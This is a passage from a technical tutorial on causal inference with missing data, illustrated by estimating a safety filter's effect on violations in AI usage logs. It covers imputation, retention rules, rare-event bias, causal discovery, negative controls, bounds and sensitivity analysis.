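If the analyst can identify the full law, every conditional distribution that imputation needs follows from it. Conversely, a correct imputation method lets the analyst identify the full law. For each pattern of gaps, the analyst can learn from the log how common the pattern is and how the recorded values are distributed within it. The imputation method supplies the distribution of the missing values given the recorded ones. Multiplying these three together gives the full law for that pattern.

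This means imputation can be valid for some MNAR data if the imputation models use the response indicators as predictors. For example, the model for violation labels would have a column for whether the tier is missing. Most software leaves these columns out unless the analyst adds them. *Multiple imputation with missing indicators as proxies for unmeasured variables* recommends adding them and their interactions as a supplement to standard imputation when estimating causal effects. An indicator that predicts the outcome can be a sign of MNAR data or unmeasured confounding.

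Karvanen and Tikka tested the theorem on large simulated datasets with two related variables, X and Y. Both variables had gaps and a true mean of zero. Y had a standard deviation of 1.41, and the table shows the bias in its estimated mean.

| What causes the gaps | Standard imputation | With response indicators | Complete records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable affects whether the other is recorded | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
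| X and its own indicator affect whether Y is recorded (a colluder) | −0.10 | −0.29 | 0.35 |
| Both of the above (a criss-cross) | 0.01 | −0.32 | 0.94 |

The full law is identifiable only in the first row, where using the response indicators removes the bias completely. In the second row, using them makes the bias worse. The 0.01 in the third row is a coincidence, since the same method overstated the mean of X by 0.12 and the standard deviation of Y by 0.10. An analyst with real data could not tell whether such a result was a coincidence.

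The theorem concerns whether correct imputation is possible in principle. The analyst still has to choose prediction models that fit, and Karvanen and Tikka did not study small samples.

Some missing values are better not imputed. Berrevoets, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out in *To Impute or not to Impute?* that the absence of a value can influence which treatment someone receives, and that filling in the value then destroys information about how the treatment was assigned. For example, if a service applies a default filter setting to accounts with no recorded tier, the analyst should keep "unknown" as a tier of its own. In other cases the treatment causes the gap, as when the service looks up an account's country only if the filter is on. Berrevoets and colleagues recommend imputing gaps that the treatment causes.

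### Overwriting recorded values

A colluder rules out conditionally complete imputation, but the target law may still be identifiable. For some of these cases, Karvanen and Tikka propose *factorizable imputation*. The analyst puts the variables in a suitable order, deletes every value that follows a missing one in the same record, then imputes the missing and deleted values in order, each from the values before it.

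An invented example shows why deleting good data helps. A tool scores the severity of a random half of 10,000 requests. One request in ten is severe, and 20% of severe requests lead to a violation, compared with 2% of the rest, so the overall violation rate is 3.8%. Among the 5,000 unscored requests, graders label 40% of those that look severe to them and 10% of the others. They label 650 requests in total, of which 49 led to violations, a rate of 7.5%. The log has no severity scores for these requests, so the analyst doesn't know how the graders chose them.

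Factorizable imputation discards the 650 labels. It first imputes severity for the unscored requests from the scored ones, of which 10% are severe. It then imputes violation labels from severity, using the violation rates among requests with both a score and a label, which are 20% for severe requests and 2% for the rest. The resulting estimate of the overall violation rate is 3.8%. In Karvanen and Tikka's simulations, this method had no bias in the mean of Y for the colluder graph, but a bias of 0.73 for each of the other two graphs in the table.

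In a more general version, the analyst keeps only the records in which a first group of variables is complete, imputes the remaining variables in order, and weights each record by the inverse of its chance of having that first group complete. Karvanen and Tikka suggest this for studies with baseline measurements and later follow-ups, because later events can't affect whether someone recorded the baseline. That reasoning doesn't apply to a log in which, for example, staff look up an account's tier after a violation, because a later event then determines whether an earlier variable is recorded.

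They combine these results in a procedure:

1. If the full law is identifiable, impute with response indicators.
2. If not, look for an ordering of the variables that allows factorizable imputation.
3. If there is none, look for a first group of variables that allows the weighted version.
4. If that fails too, use do-search or do-calculus to look for a formula for the target law, and estimate it directly.
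5. If there is no formula, try a smaller target, such as the distribution of a few of the variables.

In one simulated four-variable graph, only the fourth step worked. The means from factorizable imputation were off by 0.21 to 0.41, while two formulas for the target law were accurate to within 0.02.

### Imputation under retention rule C

Under rule C, the developer keeps 90% of unfiltered conversations with a violation but only 30% of all others. Whether the violation value is missing therefore depends on the value itself, so the full law is not identifiable. If the log still records every conversation's tier and filter setting, an analyst can still run standard imputation, which would fill the gaps as follows.

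| Tier | Filter | Missing labels | True violations among them | Imputed violations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | on | 11,200 | 560 | 560 |
| High-risk | off | 2,560 | 40 | 640 |
| Low-risk | on | 11,200 | 56 | 56 |
| Low-risk | off | 44,416 | 64 | 1,306 |

Among the retained unfiltered conversations from high-risk accounts, 25% have a violation, so the model imputes violations to the deleted ones at the same rate. But the developer deleted mostly harmless conversations. The completed datasets give the same estimate as the retained records alone, an 81% cut in violations, but the true cut is 50%.

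With many imputations, the 95% interval for this cut is about 78% to 84%. As intended, Rubin's rules include the variance between the completed datasets, which makes up more than two-thirds of the total. But the datasets differ only by chance variation in their imputed labels. They all rely on the same false assumption that deleted and retained conversations are alike, so comparing them cannot reveal the resulting error.

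Imputation sometimes reduces the bias from MNAR data without removing it. In Wang and colleagues' MNAR simulation, the bias was −36% using only the complete records and −16% using multiple imputation. The outcome in that simulation was fully recorded and helped predict the missing treatment values. Under rule C, the outcome itself is missing, and the tier and filter setting cannot correct for its effect on retention.

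Adding one column to the log could solve the problem. Suppose rule C arises as follows. A detector runs only on unfiltered conversations, and it marks six in seven of those that contain a violation and none of the harmless ones. The developer keeps every marked conversation and a random 30% of all the others. If the developer also records in every row whether the conversation was marked, retention depends only on recorded data, and the gaps are MAR.

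The analyst then needs to impute labels only for unmarked conversations. Among unfiltered high-risk accounts, about 17 of the 1,097 retained unmarked conversations (1.6%) are violations. Applying this rate to the 2,560 missing labels adds about 40 violations, which is the correct number. The same step adds 64 for low-risk accounts, and the estimated cut becomes 50%. As with refusals, the mark belongs only in the imputation model because it is a consequence of the outcome.

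### Why rare violations make imputation fragile

That correction depends on 17 violations among unfiltered high-risk accounts and about 27 among low-risk ones. Other logs contain even fewer violations. In the earlier API example, a random 1% sample of unflagged conversations yielded about 974 conversations and four violations. An imputation model would have to use those four to fill more than 96,000 missing labels. If the analyst splits the sample by tier and filter setting, each of the four groups will have one violation on average. Even if each violation is equally likely to fall in any group, there is a 91% chance that at least one group has none.

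A group without violations can make logistic regression fail, a problem known as *perfect prediction*. In the refusal example, graders labelled 800 refusals and found no violations, so the best-fitting coefficient for refusal is minus infinity. Software without a safeguard stops at a large negative number and gives it a huge standard error. Step 4 of the algorithm then shifts the coefficient at random, which can make it positive in almost half of the datasets. In those datasets, all 7,200 ungraded refusals become violations, and the group's violation rate jumps from 5% to 50%.

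White, Daniel and Royston (2010), in *Avoiding bias due to perfect prediction in multiple imputation*, warn that automated procedures can give severely biased results when perfect prediction occurs. Their remedies include bootstrap methods, penalised regression (which keeps coefficients from becoming extreme) and adding a few artificial records. Some software stops with an error instead, which is inconvenient but safer than returning a wrong answer. Stata did this on a dataset of 70 cases in *Practical strategies for handling breakdown of multiple imputation procedures*.

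Even without perfect prediction, a small number of violations can distort the estimates. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) describes *rare-events bias*, in which logistic regression on small samples with few events predicts probabilities that are too low on average. One rule of thumb is to have 10 to 20 events per predictor, so four violations would be too few for even one. *Reference‐Based Multiple Imputation for Longitudinal Binary Data* found that two other methods for imputing yes-or-no outcomes may both be biased when the outcome occurs in 10% of cases or fewer. Every group in the running example is in that range.

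The usual confidence intervals also become unreliable when rates are close to zero or one. *Multiple Imputation for Small, Extremely High Efficacy Clinical Trials with Binary Endpoints* (2025) simulated trials with success rates as high as 99% and samples as small as 50. After multiple imputation, the coverage of standard 95% intervals fell to 47% in the worst scenario. The coverage of Wilson intervals, which suit extreme proportions better, never fell below 87%. The same problem can arise in a log of millions of conversations if graders have labelled only 50 in some group.

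Multiple imputation can work well even when outcomes are rare. *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026) simulated an outcome with a 1% probability, and some groups had no events. Three alternatives, including inverse probability weighting, produced biased estimates and unreliable standard errors. Multiple imputation avoided both problems because filling the gaps let it use more of the events. A developer could expect a similar benefit if many conversations with a known violation lack a tier or filter setting, but not if the violation labels themselves are missing, because imputation then has no extra events to use.

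## The full procedure on simulated data

Identification, imputation and estimation can each be sound in theory and still fail when combined, for example if the imputation model misses a pattern that the effect formula depends on. Simulated data allow a direct check because we know the true effect from the equations that generated them. Karvanen ran the whole procedure on such data in 2014.

The first four of the seven steps need only the graph. The analyst draws it, adds the study design and the causes of missing values, checks that the effect is identifiable, and uses do-calculus to derive a formula for the effect in terms of observational distributions. An analyst can therefore discover that an effect is unidentifiable before imputing anything. In the last three steps, the analyst imputes the missing values, fits flexible models for the distributions in the formula, and combines those models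 to predict the effect, pooling across the imputed datasets.

### The simulated data

Karvanen used the front-door graph, with X as the treatment, Z as the mediator, Y as the outcome and U as the hidden confounder. Pearl's version of the example has smoking as X, tar in the lungs as Z and the risk of lung cancer as Y. Karvanen made all the variables continuous and the effects strongly curved:

- U is standard normal.
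- X = X′ + U, where X′ is uniform between −2 and 2.
- Z = 4φ(X) + noise, where φ is the standard normal bell curve and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.
- Y = φ(Z − 0.5) + 0.3Z − 0.1U.

Z peaks at about 1.6 when X is 0 and falls on either side. Under these equations, setting X to 0 would give an average Y of about 0.70, and setting it to −2 or 2 would give about 0.45. In the raw data, however, the average Y is about 0.53 for records with X near −2 and about 0.37 for those with X near 2, because U raises X and lowers Y. An analyst who trusted the raw trend would wrongly conclude that a high X is worse for Y than a low one.

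Karvanen drew 20,000 records and then deleted some values of X and Z with probabilities that depended on Y. X was missing in 6% of records, Z in 26% and both in 1.5%, which left about 70% of records complete. Most of the missing Z values came from records with a low Y. The probability of keeping Z was 58% at Y = 0.3 and 96% at Y = 0.7. Y was never missing. In the extended graph, conditioning on Y separates each response indicator from the variable it describes, so the data are missing at random (MAR).

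### Why the default imputation failed

Karvanen imputed with mice, a package for the statistical language R. Its default method, *predictive mean matching*, uses a linear model to predict each missing value, finds records with similar predictions, and copies the recorded value from one of them.

This failed because most values of Z are compatible with two very different values of X. For example, Z is about 0.97 both when X is 1 and when X is −1. A linear model can't represent a distribution with two peaks, so it would impute a value of X near 0, where Z should be about 1.6. Karvanen replaced X in the imputation model with two variables, its absolute value and its sign, and replaced the linear models with *generalized additive models*, which fit smooth curves. Karvanen then checked the fit by comparing the imputed values with the recorded ones by eye.

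The same problem could occur in a usage log. Suppose new accounts and old, stolen ones both tend to get safety flags. If a flagged account has no recorded age, it is probably either a few days or several years old, but a linear model might predict eighteen months. This could happen even with MAR data, and the software would report no error.

### What the procedure recovered

To estimate the average of Y under do(X = x), Karvanen drew a value of Z for every record from the estimated distribution of Z at that x. A second model predicted Y from the drawn Z and the record's own X, and the estimate was the average of these predictions. Karvanen repeated this for ten imputed datasets.

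For X between −2 and 2, a range that contains about four-fifths of the records, the estimates of the average effect showed no significant bias. Neither did the estimates of the distribution of Y after the intervention, which Karvanen checked at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Analyzing only the complete records systematically overestimated the average, as expected when records with a low Y are the most likely to lose a value.

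Karvanen demonstrated the procedure on a single simulated dataset and did not test how often its confidence intervals contain the true effect. Karvanen noted that sampling variability was not an issue with so many records.

The success also depended on extrapolation. To estimate the effect of setting X to 0, the front-door formula needs the average Y among records with X = 2 and Z near 1.6. No such records exist, because Z is about 0.2 when X is 2 and the noise is far too small to bring it near 1.6. Karvanen acknowledges that some combinations of values are absent and that the approach works only if the fitted models can reliably interpolate or extrapolate.

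In this case they could, because a basic generalized additive model adds one curve for X to another for Z. The simulated Y has exactly that form, since U only adds to or subtracts from it. If U had changed how strongly Z affects Y, the same model could have extrapolated wrongly, with few records to reveal the mistake. The filter example had the same problem when every high-risk conversation was filtered.

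### The test's assumptions in a usage log

| Assumption | In Karvanen's data | In usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | Karvanen wrote the equations, so the graph had to be right | The routing code shows what determines the filter setting, but not how users' intent affects refusals |
| Random sample | Every member of the population could enter the data | Conversations under zero data retention never enter the log |
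| Missing at random | Gaps depended only on Y | Some gaps depend on users' reactions or on unrecorded content |
| Fully observed outcome | All 20,000 records had a value of Y | The violation label is often the missing value |
| Large sample | 20,000 different values of Y | Many conversations, but often few violations |
| Smooth effect | A small change in X made a small change in Y | The filter is usually either on or off |

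The most serious difference is the missing outcome. In Karvanen's simulation, Y was complete, explained all the gaps, and helped predict the missing values. A log would resemble this if every conversation had a violation label and some lacked a tier or a filter setting. More often the label is missing, as it is for customers with zero data retention. If Karvanen had applied the same deletion rule to Y instead of Z, low values of Y would have been likely to be missing. This is called self-censoring, and it would have made standard imputation invalid.

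Sample size is harder to compare. OpenAI has estimated how often 19 kinds of misbehaviour occur in production by having a language model grade roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model, ten times Karvanen's sample. But if one kind of misbehaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 200,000 will contain only about 20 cases, which the analyst must then divide by filter setting and account tier.

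Smoothness matters less for a filter that is either on or off. The analyst can estimate a separate violation rate for each group of conversations without fitting a curve, as long as every group contains enough conversations. But the analyst can't use neighbouring values to learn about an empty group. A classifier with an adjustable threshold is closer to Karvanen's setting, because a small change in the threshold often changes the share of requests it blocks only slightly.

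### Performance under other missingness graphs

Karvanen tested one pattern of missingness, while Zhang and colleagues ran simulations for all ten graphs whose recoverability they had studied. They modelled their data on the study of cannabis use and mental health that they also used in their work on auxiliary variables.

Each simulated dataset had a yes-or-no treatment, a continuous outcome and five confounders, with a true average effect of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues removed 20% of the values of the treatment and the outcome, and 15% of the values of two confounders, leaving about 55% of records complete. They generated 2,000 datasets for each scenario and compared six versions of multiple imputation with an analysis of complete records. They also included a hidden common cause of the response indicators, which they had excluded from their recoverability proofs.

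The table shows the bias as a percentage of the true effect when half of the people received the treatment. It leaves out the scenario in which the effect varied most strongly with an incomplete confounder.

| What causes the gaps | Recoverable in theory? | Bias, complete records | Bias, multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variable causes its own gaps, and the outcome causes none | Yes | Under 8% | Under 8% |
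| No variable causes its own gaps, but the outcome causes gaps in others | Yes | Over 62% | Under 15% |
| The treatment and a confounder cause their own gaps, and the outcome causes none | No | Under 14% | Under 14% |
| The treatment and a confounder cause their own gaps, and the outcome causes gaps in at least one of them | No | Over 22% | Over 15% |
| The outcome causes its own gaps | No (partly conjecture) | Over 32% | Over 32% |

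The second row is closest to Karvanen's test, and imputation again did much better than dropping incomplete records. In the third row, the bias was surprisingly small, given that the effect is unrecoverable in theory. When gaps depend on the treatment and the confounders but not on the outcome, comparisons between treated and untreated people with the same confounders remain correct. The analyst gets the size of each confounder group wrong, but this biases the estimate only if the effect differs between groups. In the scenario left out of the table, the effect differed greatly between groups, and the bias reached 34% for one of these graphs. An imputation method designed to be compatible with the outcome model kept the bias below 4%.

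This suggests that, for a usage log, a retention rule based on account tier carries less risk of bias than one based on the model's output. Every graph in the table with a large bias has an arrow from the outcome to a response indicator, so a sensible first question is whether violations affect which records survive.

Results were generally worse when only 10% of people received the treatment. For the graph in the second row, the bias of multiple imputation ranged from 18% to 99% in the scenarios where the treatment and a confounder jointly affected the gaps. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because some subgroups happened to include no treated people, or because the imputed values varied too much. Their datasets had between 1,400 and 2,700 records each, and they made only five imputations. A developer that tries a filter on a tenth of its traffic would usually have far more records,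 though perhaps not many more violations. Zhang and colleagues did not simulate yes-or-no outcomes, and they recommend that others do.

The percentages also depend on how strongly the variables are related. In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, the causal structure that biased nearly every version of imputation when associations were strong caused little bias in more realistic simulations with gaps in several variables. The researchers could not say whether the weaker associations or the larger number of imputation models explained the difference. A developer therefore can't predict how large the bias in its own log will be from the graph alone.

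### When the outcome causes its own gaps

In the first of these studies, Zhang and colleagues also considered which graph fitted the real cannabis data. Participants might not admit to using cannabis because it was illegal and carried a stigma, and poor mental health might stop them from returning the final questionnaire. If all the arrows the researchers judged likely were present, the closest graph was one in which the treatment, a confounder and the outcome each affect whether their own values are missing. The seven methods gave similar estimates, from 0.18 to 0.25, but judging by the simulations, all of these estimates were probably biased.

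For such cases they recommend sensitivity analysis based on external information, such as *delta adjustment*. The analyst shifts the imputed values by an amount that represents how missing values might differ from recorded ones, then repeats the analysis for a range of plausible amounts.

Under retention rule C, for example, standard imputation overstated how much the filter reduced violations, because the deleted unfiltered conversations were mostly harmless. To correct for this, the analyst could multiply the imputed odds of a violation in those conversations by a factor below 1 and leave the odds for filtered conversations unchanged.

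| Odds of a violation in deleted unfiltered conversations, relative to retained ones | Estimated rate with the filter off | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 7.35% | 81% |
| One quarter | 3.92% | 64% |
| One twenty-first | 2.80% | 50% |

The last row is correct, but the analyst can't tell that from the violation labels in the log and has to use the retention code. For unfiltered conversations, the code keeps 90% of violations, or nine for every one deleted, and 30% of the rest, or three for every seven deleted. The first ratio is 21 times the second, so the odds of a violation among deleted conversations must be one twenty-first of the odds among retained ones. If users had deleted the conversations themselves, the developer would have no code to consult and could only report the range of estimates.

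## When the causal graph is uncertain

In the last example, the developer could find the correct row because its own code decided which conversations to keep. The developer can also look up some of the rest of the causal graph, but it has to guess the other parts.

### What the developer can look up

The developer can find the causes of the filter setting in the assignment code, and many causes of missing records in the retention rules. The release history records when each version of the filter and the model went live. These three sources also help to justify leaving arrows out of the graph. For example, if the assignment code never reads a user's country, country has no direct effect on the filter setting.

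The analyst has to guess most of what happens on the user's side. The logged prompts give only clues about intent. The release history may show that a retrained model went live in the same week as the filter, but not how much the new model changed the violation rate. It also omits events outside the company, such as a rival's price cut or a newly published jailbreak.

### Users who react to the filter

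The graphs so far describe a single conversation, and the estimates treat conversations as separate. That assumption is wrong if there is *interference*, meaning the treatment of one conversation affects the outcome of another.

Suppose a developer picks 200,000 conversations and switches the filter on for a random half of them. Without the filter, each half would have 1,000 violations. The filter blocks 500, but 300 of the blocked users open a new account, which starts with the filter off, and commit the violation there. The log then has 500 violations with the filter on and 1,300 with it off, so the filter appears to cut violations by 62%.

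If the filter were on for everyone, it would also apply to these second attempts. It would block 1,000 of the 2,000 first attempts, 600 of those users would try again, and 300 would succeed. The total would be 1,300 violations instead of 2,000, a reduction of only 35%. Random assignment does not remove the error, because blocked users add violations to the comparison group. Counting violations per person instead of per conversation would help only if the developer can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

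*Adaptation* makes the effect change over time. While a filter covers a third of traffic, a blocked attacker can often try again. Once it covers all traffic, attackers have more reason to look for a way around it, and an attacker who finds one can share it across many accounts. The effect under partial coverage may therefore overstate the effect under full coverage, and the first week's effect may overstate the tenth's. A developer can estimate the effect separately for each week since launch. A steady decline would suggest adaptation, but a stable effect would not rule out a successful attack later.

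*Displacement* means that the harm moves elsewhere. Suppose a new filter displays a warning without changing any responses, and half of the 20,000 high-risk conversations move to another service. If the violation rate is 10% for high-risk accounts and 1% for low-risk ones, logged violations fall from 2,800 in 100,000 conversations to 1,800 in 90,000. The number of violations falls by 36%, and the rate falls from 2.8% to 2.0%. But the other service has gained 10,000 high-risk conversations, which the developer cannot see.

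### One table under two graphs

Even without any of these reactions, the answer in the running example depends on whether the account tier came before or after the filter. If the tier came first and influenced which conversations got the filter, it is a confounder, as in the original calculation. The tier would come after the filter if the developer assigned the filter at random and the filter's flags then raised an account's tier. The tier could then affect violations if, for example, the service routes high-risk accounts to a weaker model that is easier to trick.

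| | Tier is a confounder | Tier is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow between tier and filter | Tier → filter | Filter → tier |
| Adjust for tier? | Yes | No |
| Violation rate, filter on for everyone | 1.4% | 2.75% |
| Violation rate, filter off for everyone | 2.8% | 1.53% |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 1.80 |

If the tier is a mediator, the filter halves the violation rate within each tier but also increases the share of conversations in the high-risk tier from 6% to 50%, which multiplies violations by 3.6. Multiplying the two effects gives the total effect of 1.80. An analyst who adjusted for the tier would report only the halving and recommend a filter that increases violations overall.

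The tier may also both affect the filter and later change in response to the filter's flags. If the database stores only the latest tier, it overwrites a confounder with a mediator, and neither ratio is reliable. The developer can avoid this by saving the tier at the start of each conversation.

Real data can be just as ambiguous. Lin and Liu (2026), in *When Listwise Deletion Works*, used a survey of Jewish Israelis to study how conscientiousness affects support for a two-state solution. They kept the 803 respondents who had answered every relevant question. The political scientists they cite disagree about whether conscientiousness influences authoritarian tendency or the reverse. In the first case, authoritarian tendency is a mediator, and the total effect of conscientiousness is −0.560. In the second, it is a confounder, and the total effect is −0.305.

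Lin and Liu then removed some answers about the two-state solution, choosing at random among respondents with low conscientiousness and high authoritarian tendency. The missing answers were MAR under both graphs. When authoritarian tendency was a mediator, multiple imputation recovered the correct −0.560, provided that the imputation model included authoritarian tendency and the final regression left it out. Under the confounder graph, the final regression has to include it, and imputation could not show which regression to run.

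Arrows into the response indicators can matter as much. In another of Lin and Liu's simulations, the true effect was 1 and a confounder was missing from 25% of records. They compared three causes of the gaps. The data were MNAR in all three cases, and the overall chance of a gap at each value of the confounder was the same. When only the confounder affected its own missingness, dropping incomplete records recovered the true effect. When an unrecorded cause of the outcome also affected missingness, dropping them still worked if the analyst weighted the remaining records by their probability of treatment.

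In the remaining case, that unrecorded cause made the confounder less likely to be missing for treated people and more likely to be missing for untreated people. Dropping records, weighting and imputation all failed, and in one group the estimated effect was 2 instead of 1. A log could have this structure if a service saves suspicious-looking conversations only when the filter is off. An analyst who knew only how often the confounder was missing at each of its values could not tell these cases apart.

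### Graphs that fit the same data

Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences. Both graphs in the table link every pair of variables, so neither implies any independence. A million more conversations with the same three columns would not help the analyst choose between them.

A fourth column in the log might show how the developer assigned the filter. Suppose the column records whether users pay by prepaid card, which the developer counts as a sign of risk when it sorts users into tiers. If the developer assigned the filter at random, prepaid cards should be equally common in filtered and unfiltered conversations. If it assigned the filter by tier, they should be more common in filtered conversations overall but equally common in both groups within each tier. If prepaid cards make up half of the high-risk tier and a tenth of the low-risk tier, their overall share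 would be 30% in filtered conversations and 12% in unfiltered ones.

*Causal discovery* algorithms run many such comparisons to reconstruct a graph from data. Witte, Foraita and Didelez (2021), in *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data*, describe the most popular one, PC:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, alone or given other variables, and remove the link if it is.
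3. Find colliders. If card type and filter are both linked to the tier, and are independent without conditioning on it, the arrows must run from each of them into the tier.
4. Orient further links where the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider.

PC usually returns a set of equivalent graphs, in which some links have no direction. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no effects cancel exactly and make causally linked variables look independent. The first assumption is hard to defend for a usage log because user intent can be a hidden common cause. A related algorithm, FCI, allows hidden causes but usually leaves more links undecided.

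### Discovery with missing values

Missing data adds further problems. In a health study of 657 children described by Witte and colleagues, 10.9% of the values were missing, but only 78 children had complete records. An analyst can keep more of the data by dropping a record only from the tests that use the missing value.

However, deletion can create false links if a collider affects which records remain. Suppose card type and filter are independent, both affect the tier, and the log keeps more high-risk than low-risk conversations. Card type and filter will then be associated among the remaining records, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the developer did not assign the filter at random.

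Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* that an analyst who could learn the causal graph from complete data can still learn it from incomplete data, even when the data are MNAR, under three conditions: no hidden confounders, no variable that directly causes its own missingness, and no response indicator that affects another. These conditions avoid a circular problem, since recovering a distribution from MNAR data normally requires the graph that the analyst is trying to find. Usage logs are likely to violate the first condition, because user intent is a hidden confounder, and the second whenever users delete conversations because of what the model said.

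Filling in missing values before testing for independence can also produce false links, especially in large logs. *PAIR-CI* (Robinson and Lall, 2026) showed that if imputation errors make two independent variables look related, a test that can detect any real association with enough data will also report a false link with enough data. In the paper's simulations with MNAR data, existing tests on imputed data reported false links 28% to 45% of the time, against an intended 5%.

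Their alternative compares two prediction models that use the same imputed values. One includes the variable being tested, and the other includes a shuffled substitute. Imputation errors affect both models and so largely cancel. Across the simulations, the method's average rate of false links was at most 3.6%. When relationships were linear, though, an established method recovered the whole graph better.

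### Identification from a set of graphs

If several causal graphs are consistent with the data, the analyst can work out what each one implies about the effect. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo automated this in *Do-calculus when the True Graph Is Unknown* (2015). Their program takes a graph from the set and searches for a formula for the effect. If it finds one, it records the estimate and discards every graph in which the same derivation is valid. If it finds none, it records "NA" and discards the graphs with the same obstacle. It repeats this until no graphs remain.

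One of their examples has the same structure as the running example, with three variables, no independences and a known order. For the filter, the developer would know that the rating came before the filter and the filter before any violation. The program finds three formulas, as well as some graphs for which no formula exists. The table applies these results to the filter.

| What the graph implies | Filter on | Filter off | Ratio |
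|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for tier removes all confounding | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.50 |
| The filter has no effect, and a hidden cause links it to violations | 1.92% | 1.92% | 1.00 |
| Nothing confounds the filter's effect, and tier is a collider | 2.75% | 1.53% | 1.80 |
| The filter has an effect, and a hidden cause also links it to violations | NA | NA | NA |

The order of events rules out the graph in which the filter changes an account's tier, but the raw ratio of 1.80 could still be correct. Suppose the developer introduced the filter region by region, and region and user intent both affect an account's tier, while the tier itself affects nothing. The raw comparison is then correct if region affects violations only through the filter, and adjusting for the tier would create a false association between region and intent.

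Reading the assignment code can resolve the uncertainty and is much more informative here than any analysis of the three columns. If the code sets the filter using only the tier and a random number, no hidden cause can affect the filter, and only the ratio of 0.50 remains.

Hyttinen and colleagues' simulations suggest that such ambiguity is common. They generated random graphs with five variables and checked whether the effect of one variable on another was identifiable. When the treatment did affect the outcome and the analyst knew only the set of equivalent graphs, the effect was almost never identifiable. Adding the causal order made it identifiable in only a few more cases.

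Standard methods need a fully specified causal graph, which Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues call "an Achilles heel" in *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence* (2022). Their algorithm looks for a single formula for the effect, valid for every graph in an equivalence class. The algorithm is complete, so if it fails, no method can identify the effect from that class and the observed distribution alone. It would fail for the three columns in the running example.

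*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* extends this to datasets in which some cases never appear. Its algorithm identifies the effect among the cases that do appear. In the displacement example, that would be the violation rate among users who stayed, so even a perfect estimate would omit harm at the other service.

A developer may think one arrow is much less likely than another. *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks* (Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2022) assigns each arrow a probability, which may come from expert opinion or a statistical test, and looks for the formula most likely to be valid. The method relies on the fact that removing arrows from a graph never invalidates a formula that was valid before. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that intent affects refusals directly, and a 10% chance that the filter affects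 harm other than through refusals. If these chances are independent and the rest of the graph is right, the front-door formula has at least a 72% chance of being valid.

The most probable graph may not give the formula that is most likely to be valid. In Akbari and colleagues' example, one formula requires the absence of one link that has a 90% chance of existing, so the formula has at least a 10% chance of being valid. Another requires the absence of two links that each have a 70% chance of existing, so its chance of being valid is 9%. But the most probable graph that supports the second formula has a probability of 8.1%, compared with 4.9% for the first. Finding the best choice in a large graph can take a very long time because the problem is NP-complete.

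Even when a developer can assign a probability to each graph, it is more useful to report both ratios, with the assumption behind each, than to average them, because one would support keeping the filter and the other removing it. If the developer is 80% sure that the tier is a confounder (a ratio of 0.50) and 20% sure that it is a mediator (1.80), the weighted average is 0.76, a 24% cut that neither graph implies.

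### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the mitigation should have no effect, so any apparent effect is a sign of bias. Suppose a filter checks only for dangerous biology. After adjusting for tier, the analyst finds a ratio of 0.50 for biology violations, but the same calculation for copyright violations gives 0.80. Something other than the filter must have brought the copyright ratio below 1. Perhaps filtered users were less hostile than unfiltered users in the same tier, or a new model launched at the same time as the filter.

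If the same bias changes both kinds of violation by the same factor, dividing 0.50 by 0.80 gives a corrected ratio of about 0.63. But a jailbreak that works only for biology would not affect the copyright figure, so a copyright ratio of 1.00 would not prove that the biology estimate was unbiased. The filter could also affect the control indirectly by driving away hostile users, which would remove their copyright violations from the log too.

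A developer can also run a new filter silently before launch, marking it as on for the usual conversations without letting it change anything. The adjusted ratio for violations should then be close to 1. A ratio clearly different from 1 would suggest that the adjustment formula is missing a confounder. This test uses the same kind of violation as the real analysis, but it cannot show how users will react once the filter starts blocking them.

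### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can put worst-case limits on missing labels, just as on the unknown violation rate of accounts that always have the filter on. These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Retention rule C, which keeps 90% of unfiltered violations but 30% of everything else, is a useful test because the correct answer is known.

In the high-risk tier with the filter off, the log keeps labels for 1,440 of 4,000 conversations, including 360 violations. If none of the 2,560 missing conversations had a violation, the rate would be 9%. If all of them did, it would be 73%. With the filter on, the log keeps labels for 4,800 of 16,000 conversations, including 240 violations, so the rate is between 1.5% and 71.5%. The filter could have cut the violation rate by as much as 98% or multiplied it by almost eight.

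A modest assumption narrows the bounds a great deal. If the developer knows that its rule favours keeping violations, it can assume that violations are no more common among deleted conversations than among retained ones of the same tier and filter setting. The violation rates among retained conversations are then upper limits.

| High-risk tier | Filter off | Filter on | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
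| No assumption | 9% to 73% | 1.5% to 71.5% | From a 98% cut to an almost eightfold increase |
| Violations no more common among deleted conversations | 9% to 25% | 1.5% to 5% | A cut of 44% to 94% |

The true violation rates are 10% and 5%, a reduction of 50%. The developer still could not say exactly how well the filter worked, but it could say that violations fell by at least 44%, ignoring chance variation. Including the low-risk tier gives the same range. If users also deleted many conversations with violations, the assumption would be wrong and the reduction could be less than 44%.

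### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds give extreme values the same weight as likely ones. A sensitivity analysis, such as delta adjustment, instead uses a range of plausible values. In a simple version, the analyst assumes that the violation rate among missing conversations is some multiple of the rate among retained ones.

The analysis must allow the multiple to differ between filtered and unfiltered conversations. Under rule C, 25% of the retained unfiltered conversations in the high-risk tier have a violation, compared with 1.6% (40 of 2,560) of the missing ones, so the correct multiple is about 0.06. With the filter on, the rate is 5% among both retained and missing conversations, so the correct multiple is 1.

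| Multiple, filter off | Multiple, filter on | Rate, filter off | Rate, filter on | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% | 3.3% | 81% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 10% | 1.7% | 83% |
| 0.06 | 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |

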